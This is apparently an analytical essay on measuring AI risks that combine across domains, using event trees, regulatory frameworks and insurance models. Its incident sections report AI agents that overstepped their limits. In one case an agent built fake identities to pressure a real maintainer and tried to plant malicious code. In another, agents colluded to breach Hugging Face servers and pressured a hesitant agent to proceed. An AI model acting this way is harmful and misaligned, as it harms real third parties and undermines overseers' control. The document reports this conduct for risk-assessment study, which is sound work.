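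The marginal estimates may be unreliable. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. The definition of catastrophe is also broad enough to include both a $100 billion financial loss and the deaths of a million people, so two experts who agree on 10% might be imagining different events. If the marginals are too high, joint estimates based on them will probably be too high too, even with a careful model of the dependence.

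A future survey could ask about dependence directly. The simplest question is how likely a catastrophe in one domain would be if one happened in another. An expert who gives the first catastrophe a 10% chance, and the second a 30% chance if the first happens, has put the chance of both at 3%. But 24 domains make 276 pairs, far too many to ask about, and even answers for every pair would not determine the chance of three or more catastrophes.

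Asking the experts about a common cause would be more manageable. They could estimate the chance that a leading model's safeguards fail on a large scale, and then the chance of catastrophe in each domain if the safeguards fail and if they hold. That takes 49 questions for all 24 domains, or nine for the four domains in the European Code of Practice. If the experts also accepted that the catastrophes were independent of one another in each case, the probability of every combination could be calculated from their answers. This assumption would ignore other shared causes, such as a war or a race between states, but the experts could dispute it openly, whereas a reader who simply multiplies the probabilities for each domain assumes independence on their behalf.

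## Harms that combine in one chain of events

A harm in one domain can make a harm in another possible, rather than merely occurring in the same period. Suppose an attacker uses an AI system to trick a hospital employee into revealing a password, then uses the same system to shut down the hospital's network. The deception enables the intrusion, so an employee who recognized the deception might prevent the whole attack. Harms can also be linked in a different way, when the same safeguards protect against both. If those safeguards fail and two attacks become more likely, police who stop one attack do nothing to stop the other.

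### Trees and networks

Engineers often represent such chains with event trees, fault trees and Bayesian networks, all of which Touzet and colleagues adapt to AI.

An event tree starts with one event and works forward. In one example, a developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without sufficient safeguards. The tree then branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether an undetected attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure. The analyst gives each branch a probability, given the earlier steps on the path, and multiplies these to get the probability of each outcome. This chain can begin with deceptive messages and end in a power cut, so it crosses the usual boundaries between domains.

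A fault tree works backwards from the harm. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that would cause the harm. If a cut set includes events from two domains, testing each domain separately will not cover that combination.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect each event or condition to the ones it affects. It can represent a condition that influences several steps, such as the attacker's resources, and evidence about one step changes the estimates for the others. But the arrows are strong assumptions, which Touzet and colleagues say can be difficult to validate.

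### How better persuasion can raise cyber risk

Suppose an attacker uses an AI system to try to sabotage a company. The attacker first attempts a technical break-in, which has a 5% chance of working. If that fails, the attacker tries to deceive an employee into granting access, which has a 10% chance of working. Once inside, the attacker has a 40% chance of causing severe damage. The developer then releases a new version that raises the deception's chance of working from 10% to 40% but is no better at anything else. These figures are invented.

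| Path to severe damage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in works, then sabotage | 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.0% | 0.05 × 0.4 = 2.0% |
| Break-in fails, deception works, then sabotage | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 3.8% | 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 15.2% |
| Total | 5.8% | 17.2% |

The chance of severe cyber harm has almost tripled, although the system's cyber capability is unchanged.

Separate tests could easily miss this. A cyber test on a simulated network with no employees would give 2% for both versions, so neither would cross a threshold of 10%. A deception test would show the rise from 10% to 40%, but the new version would still not cross a threshold of 50%. It would therefore count as crossing the threshold in zero domains, even though its real chance of causing severe cyber harm was well above the 10% threshold. Existing persuasion tests are even less likely to reveal the problem, since they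 mostly measure opinions and small sums of money rather than willingness to hand over access.

The fault tree for this example has two minimal cut sets: break-in with sabotage, and deception with sabotage. Sabotage appears in both, so halving its chance of success, perhaps with better backups, would halve the new version's total to 8.6%. Blocking every technical break-in would reduce the total only to 16%.

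Improvements in two domains can also raise the total by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the old version became twice as good at sabotage, the total would rise from 5.8% to 11.6%. Better persuasion alone would raise it to 17.2%. Adding the two gains to the original 5.8% gives 23%, but a system with both improvements would reach 34.4%. An evaluator could look for this effect by running the same agent on a simulated network, with and without simulated employees it can write to, before and after each improvement.

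A Bayesian network becomes useful when companies differ. Suppose the new version's deception and the sabotage each have a 10% chance of succeeding at the careful half of companies and a 70% chance at the careless half. Both chances still average 40%, but the chance of severe damage at a randomly chosen company rises from 17.2% to about 26%. This is because an employee who falls for the deception probably works at a careless company, where sabotage is also easier.

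### Fake identities in a cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered a chain of this kind in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at a cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten attempts, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

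In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) recounts that the agent had failed with the exercise's intended methods and wrongly assumed that the project belonged to its target. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused.

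The malicious code falls under cyber offence and the fake identities under manipulation. Since nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, the case also bears on loss of control. The harm was not severe in any of these domains. AISI reported some limited effects in contained circumstances, and AISI (2026) said in an October follow-up that the incident had caused no real-world harm. Still, the chain resembles the invented one, because the agent turned to deception after technical methods had failed. The Record describes its main strategy as social rather than technical, unlike those in other recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. A score that recorded only whether the agent solved the exercise would have missed the deception.

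Anthropic later replayed parts of the incident, which produced estimates for individual steps that are rarely available. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that, from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Infobae reports that the figure for Mythos 5 fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that it might harm real people. But once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

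These are conditional probabilities, like those on the branches of an event tree. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that only nine of Mythos 5's 43 original attempts included any unsanctioned action. The replays also suggest that a warning works much better before the first harmful step than after it, so an evaluator who tested warnings only at the start would overestimate their value later in the chain.

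Asking a model about a step in the chain is a poor substitute for observing what it does at that step. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies.

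### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents did more actual damage when they broke into Hugging Face the same month. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to exchange messages, although most were supposed to work separately. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and limited private data. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) notes that the attack was detected and remediated.

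The breach involved cyber offence and loss of control, which CSIS describes as multiplying each other's risk. None of these accounts reports deaths or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so the breach does not appear to have been severe in either domain by California's benchmark. The harm was real, but it was mainly of one kind, the compromise of computer systems. Loss of control caused that harm, so recording it as a second harm would count the same harm twice.

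The agents in this chain influenced one another, although deceiving people was not a central part of it. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A persuasion test with only human participants would not show how a model responds to such pressure.

The breach also exposes a weakness in simple event trees. In early July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service that the agents had been using to communicate, which erased their messages. Within days, the agents found another way to use it. A tree with a single branch for "safeguard holds" would have missed the second attempt. If a safeguard stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will get through. The true chance may be higher because attackers learn from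 failure, as Touzet and colleagues point out.

### Several harms in one incident record

Incident databases could show how often harms occur together if each record can hold more than one, as in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses an export from it of 1,498 incidents, each rated for ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and privacy harm. Each kind has separate ratings from 0 to 5 for direct harm, indirect harm, and harm that the rater inferred from the description. If a chatbot tricked someone into revealing medical records and a criminal used them for blackmail, the entry might show direct harm to privacy and indirect financial harm.

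The tracker also assigns each incident to a single domain, such as "malicious actors" or "misinformation". An analyst who used only that field would miss any overlap between domains. Even the full ratings do not record which harm led to which, so a chain of harms could look the same as unrelated harms that happened to occur together.

To count overlaps, the analyst also needs a cut-off. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the incidents are rated 1. If every rating above zero counted, most incidents would seem to combine several harms. A cut-off of 4 would be closer to severe harm. The analyst could then compare how many incidents reach 4 for two kinds of harm with how many would be expected to by chance, as in the test suggested for SHARP's worst prompts. The analyst would still have to check that raters had not recorded the same loss under two headings.

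### Concentration is not co-occurrence

Two recent studies use such ratings to set priorities, but neither measures overlap. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge the severity of harms in incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Their AIH score measures how far the ratings for one kind of harm lean towards the severe end of the scale. Political and physical harms scored highest, and the ranking was stable when the researchers simulated annotation errors. Such errors are a concern because, according to evidence cited in the paper, curators of another database often rate the same incident differently.

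For ranked data, AIH still in effect assumes that severity levels are evenly spaced, although it is meant to avoid this assumption. Vei and colleagues explain that AIH is then a linear transformation of an older index that averages ranks, and averaging ranks treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

Giudici and colleagues calculated AIH for the MIT data and then tried to combine the direct, indirect and inferred ratings. Their method extends the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed. A Lorenz zonoid is a shape that does the same for several quantities at once. For each kind of harm, they made a table with a row for each severity level from 1 to 5 and a column for each type of rating. The entries are numbers of incidents. One of their indices, the relative distance-Gini, measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the rows:

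*R* = [1 ÷ (2*dn*²)] × Σ √[Σ (difference between two rows ÷ column mean)²]

The inner sum runs over the *d* = 3 columns and the outer sum over every ordered pair of the *n* = 5 rows.

| Kind of harm | AIH for direct harm | Relative distance-Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 |
| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 |

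The two measures rank these harms in opposite orders. If every incident had the same rating in all three columns, the Gini index would be 0.462. The index for environmental harm is within 0.001 of that, and its low AIH shows that the shared rating is near the bottom of the scale. Environmental harm ranks first on the Gini index because almost every incident did little environmental damage. The index therefore gives little reason to start with the top categories, although Giudici and colleagues suggest that they may warrant closer examination. They also warn that a high index does not by itself mean greater severity or prevalence.

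Neither measure would change if the harms were rearranged among the incidents, so neither shows the overlap any better than separate totals do. The zonoid method does not even show whether a direct harm and an indirect harm came from the same incident, because it adds up each column separately. The original MIT records contain this information, so researchers could count the overlaps without collecting new data.

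### Reports without a denominator

Even a careful count of overlaps would not give their probability. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, notes that a rate requires both the number of harms and the number of opportunities for harm. If reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much, detecting more failures or reporting more of them. Regulators can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but in most other areas nobody knows the equivalent figure.

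Choosing a denominator can be difficult even with good records. In a hospital, it could be every AI output, every clinical decision that AI informed, or every patient visit that involved AI, and each would give a different rate. For a chain from deception to intrusion, a sensible denominator would be the number of times an agent had both the tools to attack a network and a way to contact people.

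AISI's tests are unusual in that the total number of attempts is known. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 attempts by Mythos 5 (21%), one of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 by the other five models. But the attempts were not fully independent, since some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, so that agents wrongly believed they could not succeed within the rules. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, where filters are normally on.

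Reporting can distort the apparent share of incidents that combine several harms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents combine harms, and half of those reach a database because they make striking news, compared with a tenth of the rest. The database would contain ten combined incidents and 98 others, so the share would appear to be 9% instead of 2%. The share can also appear too low, for example if a company reports a data breach and a bank reports the resulting fraud, but nobody realises that both were part of the same attack.

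### Whether chains multiply speculation

With so few data, an analysis of a chain of events can be criticized for multiplying guesses together. If an analyst's estimates for five steps could each be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 32. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the typical error would still be almost fivefold. A detailed story can also seem more plausible than a vague one, although each added condition makes the story less likely.

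Chin observes that people usually discuss the most extreme AI risks in comparatively vague terms, without a concrete path from present systems to catastrophe. Leaving out the steps doesn't remove the need to guess about them. Someone who says only that AI might cause a disastrous cyberattack still has to assume that an attacker gets access and that the defences fail. Writing out the chain lets a security specialist challenge one step and a psychologist another, and lets evaluators test some of them.

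The July incidents show how much such checking can establish. AISI says that this kind of deception, which arises as an agent pursues a task, had until recently been largely theoretical. Researchers now have an observed case and some replay figures. They know much less about the next step, whether a maintainer would accept the code. One maintainer refused, but one refusal is consistent with almost any success rate. AISI also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

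Checking the steps in a chain doesn't reveal other chains that nobody has thought of. Many of OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answers to their tasks, because they wrongly believed that the scoring system also checked how they had found those answers. Few analysts would have put that in an event tree beforehand. The estimate for any one chain may therefore be too high while the estimated total is too low because it omits some chains. Touzet and colleagues also caution that people tend to give precise-looking numbers too much weight.

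This uncertainty can affect comparisons less than totals. In the invented sabotage example, the new version's 17.2% chance of severe damage assumes that sabotage has a 40% chance of succeeding. If sabotage had a 4% chance of succeeding, the total would be 1.7%. But the old version's total would fall in the same proportion, so better persuasion would still make severe damage about three times as likely. An evaluator could therefore know that the persuasion step needed testing without knowing how likely the whole attack was.

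## Using joint measures in release decisions, regulation and insurance

Counting the domains in which a system poses severe risk, or estimating how likely harms in those domains are to occur together, is useful only if the result would change a decision. If a developer already has to hold back a system because of one intolerable risk, finding a second does not change the release decision. It can change other decisions, such as how heavily to guard the model's weights.

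### Two systems with the same worst domain

Suppose two AI systems are equally dangerous in cyber offence, the worst domain for both, but one poses no other severe risk while the other also poses a severe risk in biology.

Their developers are considering stronger security for the weights. It would cost $200 million a year and cut the annual chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%. If thieves obtained either system, the expected cyber damage would be $10 billion. The system with both capabilities would add $10 billion of biological harm, with deaths converted into dollars. The expected harm that the security would prevent each year is:

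cyber only: (0.02 − 0.005) × $10 billion = $150 million

cyber and biology: (0.02 − 0.005) × $20 billion = $300 million

The stronger security is worth its cost only for the system with both capabilities. The number of dangerous capabilities isn't enough to establish this, because the second domain has to add more than about $3.3 billion to justify the security. A system barely over its biology threshold might not add that much, and one whose likely thieves were ransomware gangs with no interest in pathogens would not.

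| Decision | Cyber only | Cyber and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the system back if its cyber safeguards are inadequate | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for stronger security | No | Yes |
| Let a vetted security firm use it without cyber filters | Yes | Only if the biology filters stay on |
| Check whether one jailbreak defeats both filters | Not applicable | Yes |

In the first row, the two systems should get the same treatment because the cyber risk is enough to decide this. In the third row, a security firm needs help finding software flaws, but vetting it for that purpose is little evidence of whether its staff should have help with biological viruses. If the developer can't switch off one filter without the other, it should either vet customers for both risks or refuse them unfiltered access.

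The last row affects the choice of safeguards. If one jailbreak defeats both filters, the developer may gain more from adding a second, independent layer of protection than from improving either filter. If the filters fail separately, the developer can treat cyber offence and biology as separate problems and spend its money wherever the remaining risk is greater.

### Where to send evaluators, and whom to compare

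A joint measure can also show which missing test result matters most. Suppose a regulator requires extra security for any system with at least two severe domains, and its evaluators have time for one more test. Three systems each have one domain whose severity is undetermined. The first has no confirmed severe domains, the second has one and the third has two. The evaluators should test the second system, because only its result can change whether the extra security applies.

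Evaluators should choose differently if crossing a single threshold could stop a release, because the first system's result would also matter and might well be more urgent. They should also keep some time for tests that combine domains, such as a simulated network with employees to deceive.

Comparing providers is harder, since a company's choice of thresholds can determine its models' counts. A government department choosing between two suppliers could set its own thresholds and ask both for a result in every domain under the access it intends to buy. It should then compare the results in each domain rather than just the counts. A model that crosses the threshold in two domains may be a better choice than a model that crosses it in one, if the department can reliably filter both of the first model's capabilities but can't filter the second model's.

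### Overall risk in the European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to meet this requirement. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies that sign the Code are presumed to comply with the Act. The Code's wording is more cautious and does not treat adherence as conclusive evidence of compliance.

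Measure 4.1 of the Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each identified risk, based on what a model can do and including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must also explain and justify how they use these tiers to decide whether each risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. For the four risks that the Code specifies, they can't use another kind of criterion instead. The four include harmful manipulation, so a signatory needs tiers for it even if its voluntary framework has no threshold.

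Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must act before proceeding, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. The rule refers back to Measure 4.1, so its natural reading is that a model could fail on overall risk even if each separate risk was acceptable. CSET's summary mentions only the separate risks.

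The Code contains no method for reaching the overall judgement, and its glossary doesn't define the phrase. Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the chapter, co-wrote a 2026 review that still lists the criteria for overall risk among the open problems.

A model can pass the risk limit in every domain and still fail a limit on overall risk. Suppose a provider accepts up to a 5% chance of severe harm in each of four domains and up to a 10% chance of at least one severe harm overall. It estimates 4% in every domain, so the model passes all four separate limits. If the harms are independent, the chance of at least one is about 15%, and the model fails the overall limit. If they always happen together, the chance is only 4% and the model passes, although any severe harm would come with the other three. The provider therefore has to estimate how the harms are related and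 decide whether its overall measure should also count how many happen together.

Signatories consider interactions mainly at an earlier stage, when they identify risks. They consider whether a risk is "compounding or cascading", meaning that it can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions, as well as interactions with other AI systems. The acceptance decision must take these findings into account, but Measure 4.1 has no separate test for combinations. Signatories write scenarios for each identified risk, so a scenario in which deception leads to a network intrusion could appear under manipulation, cyber offence or both.

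A joint measure could fill some of these gaps. Signatories must already include a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later gains in capability and attackers bypassing safeguards. Their justification for overall risk could also include an exposure table, a list of safeguards shared by several domains, and the scenarios that cross domains. None of these is currently required, but the AI Office already receives much of the underlying evidence. The Model Reports it receives must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the model at its full ability, which corresponds to two rows of an exposure table.

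### Duties in California and New York

The two American state laws have no equivalent of the European test for overall risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk by the statutory harm benchmark and "a single incident" in which a model does any of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

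This definition can cover a chain of events. If a model escaped its developer's control and then shut down a hospital network, killing 60 people, the incident would qualify even though it involved two of the three kinds of conduct. But a cyberattack that killed 40 people and a separate poisoning that killed another 40 would not, because the law doesn't add deaths across incidents. The definition also excludes most persuasion, although it could cover fraud by an unsupervised model.

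California requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. It chooses its own thresholds, and the law does not forbid release above any particular level of risk.

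The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and within 15 days in California. If people are in imminent danger, the deadline is 24 hours in both states.

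Both laws require large developers to comply with their own frameworks. A company that promised extra security for any model with severe risk in two domains would be legally bound by that promise. In New York, breaking it could cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This gives a joint rule some force without changing the law, but it also discourages companies from adopting one, since a rival without the rule can't be penalized for breaking it. A company could also drop the rule if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

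### What the companies' own rules add

OpenAI assigns safeguards to each category and level. A High rating in biology, cyber offence or AI self-improvement triggers the same security standard for the model's weights. If a model already rated High in cyber offence also becomes High in biology, OpenAI adds safeguards against biological misuse, but its table of thresholds doesn't require stronger protection against theft. Both systems in the worked example would therefore get the same security, whereas using a count could trigger a higher standard for the second.

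Some parts of OpenAI's framework connect different capabilities. For models that can carry out long tasks without human direction, it lists a report on safeguards against misalignment as a potential response if any category is High or Critical. OpenAI also warns that a model with both this ability and strong cyber skills might escape monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. This is a reason to consider which capabilities a model combines as well as how many thresholds it crosses.

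OpenAI has also made major decisions based on one domain. In August 2026, it said that strengthening its safeguards throughout training was urgent because of the Hugging Face incident and the possible Critical cyber result for Astra. A count of the domains with severe risk would have added little to that decision.

Anthropic comes closest to an overall judgement. It sets thresholds by threat, but in its Risk Reports it also assesses the overall level of risk and whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify that risk. The 2026 report has a separate section for an "overall risk assessment and risk-benefit determination". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, notes that these reports appear every three to six months and cover all of the company's publicly deployed models. "Overall" can therefore mean the total across models as well as across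 threats.

Measure 4.1 of the European Code doesn't mention benefits, so a model that Anthropic considered justified by its benefits could still fail the European test if its overall risk were unacceptable. An exposure table would let outsiders see whether severe risk in a new domain had changed the company's verdict, or whether larger expected benefits had outweighed that risk.

Anthropic also warns that automated AI research could make all the other threats develop very quickly. A system that poses severe risks in biology and AI research may therefore need more attention than one that poses severe risks in biology and persuasion, even though a simple count of severe domains gives two for both.

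Google DeepMind also sets levels by domain. When it judges the residual risk in one domain, it could consider the model's severe risks in other domains too, particularly where those domains rely on the same safeguards.

### Losses that accumulate for an insurer

An insurer that covers thousands of houses on one coast limits the total it could lose to a single hurricane. Insurers call the build-up of losses from one cause "accumulation", and the same idea can apply to an AI system.

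Suppose an insurer would pay $300 million on its cyber policies after a severe cyberattack and $400 million on its life and health policies after a severe biological attack. It wants at most a 2% chance of losing more than $500 million in five years. Neither attack alone would cost that much, but both together would cost $700 million.

Suppose each attack in the earlier example has a 10% chance over five years. If the attacks are independent, the chance of both is 1%, and the insurer is within its limit. If they depend on the same system's safeguards, the chance of both is 3.25%, and the insurer is over its limit. The expected loss is $70 million in both cases, so an insurer that looked only at expected losses would miss the higher chance of both attacks.

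The insurer could reduce its cover or pay another company to take on the losses above $500 million. The expected cost of that top $200 million is $2 million if the attacks are independent and $6.5 million with the shared safeguards, before the other company adds its costs and profit. The insurer could use copulas to allow for losses of different sizes, but it would still need evidence about what the attacks have in common.

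An insurer that refuses customers who use the dangerous system can still face losses, because attackers can use that system against anyone. It can exclude biological attacks from its policies, but then the victims bear the loss. Insuring the developer's liability is simpler if the policy caps total payments. With a cap of $100 million, severe risk in a second domain may make a claim more likely but can't raise the maximum payout.

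### Gaming and other objections

Counting the domains in which a system crosses a risk threshold can hide a catastrophic risk in one domain. A rule that blocks release only when a system crosses two or more thresholds would allow the release of a system that could cause an epidemic but was harmless otherwise. Publishing the worst result beside the count helps readers see that risk, but only a separate limit on each domain would stop the release.

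Developers could also keep their models just below the thresholds. If a rule applies only to models that cross at least two thresholds, a company whose model crosses two could avoid the rule by slightly lowering one score. Chance variation in test scores makes this easier, because the company can repeat a test and report the lowest result. Suppose the threshold is 50, the model's true score is 52 and repeated tests have a standard deviation of 2 points. One test has about a 16% chance of scoring below 50. If the company runs five tests and reports the lowest score, the chance rises to 58%.

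A safety margin would make it much harder for the company to pass by repeating the test and reporting only the lowest score. If it had to score below 46, the lowest of five scores would meet that limit less than 1% of the time. The regulator should also see every run. The European Code requires Model Reports to contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, so selective reporting would breach it. Neither safeguard helps if the company deliberately tests the model badly every time, so outside evaluators also need enough access to run their own tests.

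A developer could lower the number of risk domains counted for each model by splitting one product into two models, one with cyber skills and one with biological knowledge. This reduces risk if the models have separate weights and safeguards, because a thief would have to steal both to get both capabilities. But if one interface sends each request to whichever model can answer it, users still have both capabilities. A regulator should therefore count domains per set of weights when assessing theft, and per product when assessing misuse.

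A rule triggered by crossings in two or more domains could penalize companies for testing more of them. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of crossing the threshold in each domain. A company that tests two domains has a 4% chance of finding two crossings, while one that tests eight has about a 50% chance of finding at least two.

To prevent this, a regulator could require every developer to test the same domains and treat the threshold in any untested domain as crossed until the developer supplies a result. Results in other domains would not count until the regulator added those domains for all companies. This would remove most of the penalty, but developers would still have a duty to act on a severe danger outside the list.

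The objection about false precision is harder to answer. A count of two looks exact, but if each of four entries has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 34% chance of at least one error. Publishing a range accounts for entries that assessors know are uncertain, but not for mistakes they haven't noticed. A count is therefore more suitable as a trigger for further review or extra security than as the sole basis for declaring a model safe. Critics of composite indices would add that a count treats unlike harms as equal, which is another reason to limit its consequences.

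### Three designs for a rule

A regulator could stop a release because of any one domain (a hard stop), act when a system crosses thresholds in several domains (a count trigger), or limit the total expected harm. The table applies each rule to three invented systems and shows expected harm after safeguards, in billions of dollars a year. The hard stop applies above $25 billion in any domain, the count trigger applies when at least two domains exceed $10 billion, and the limit on the total is $30 billion.

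| Expected harm in the four domains | Hard stop | Count trigger | Limit on total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 0, 0, 0 | Stopped | Not triggered | Within limit (28) |
| 12, 11, 2, 1 | Allowed | Triggered | Within limit (26) |
| 9, 9, 9, 9 | Allowed | Not triggered | Over limit (36) |

Each rule catches a system that the other two miss. Only the hard stop prevents low risk in three domains from offsetting a very high risk in the fourth. The limit on the total is the only rule that catches four moderate risks, but it doesn't account for whether the harms would happen together. The count doesn't measure this dependence either, but it points the regulator to systems where a shared failure is possible.

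A hard stop combined with a count trigger would still miss the last system. The regulator could catch it by also counting the domains in which a system crosses a lower warning line. If that line were $8 billion, for example, the last system would cross it in four domains. Counting crossings would be simpler than estimating the total, and the lines could be levels of capability instead of dollars.

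A hard stop is the easiest rule to audit because the regulator doesn't have to compare biology with cyber offence. For each domain, it needs a threshold fixed before testing, evidence that evaluators drew out the model's full ability, and evidence that the safeguards work in the version the company will release. European Model Reports contain much of this evidence, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The summaries that California and New York require companies to publish would not be enough, since an auditor can't check a test from its summary.

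To audit a count, the regulator also has to confirm that every result is for the same version under the same release condition. It needs rules for untested and undetermined domains, for overlapping categories and for what counts as one system. In risk assessments under the European Code, "model" usually covers several versions together, including versions with few safeguards, so an auditor would have to separate them before filling in a row. The chairs of the drafting groups assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have these obligations, so the work should be manageable, but they warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could soon cover hundreds of models.

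To enforce a limit on total expected harm, an auditor must check the number of attempts, their chance of success, the harm from each success and the rate for converting deaths into dollars, and must confirm that no harm is counted in two domains. The European Code lets companies describe a risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which cannot be added into a total. No credible total exists yet for biology. A regulator that imposed this limit today would mostly be auditing the developer's guesses, and a developer close to the limit would have a strong incentive to underestimate.
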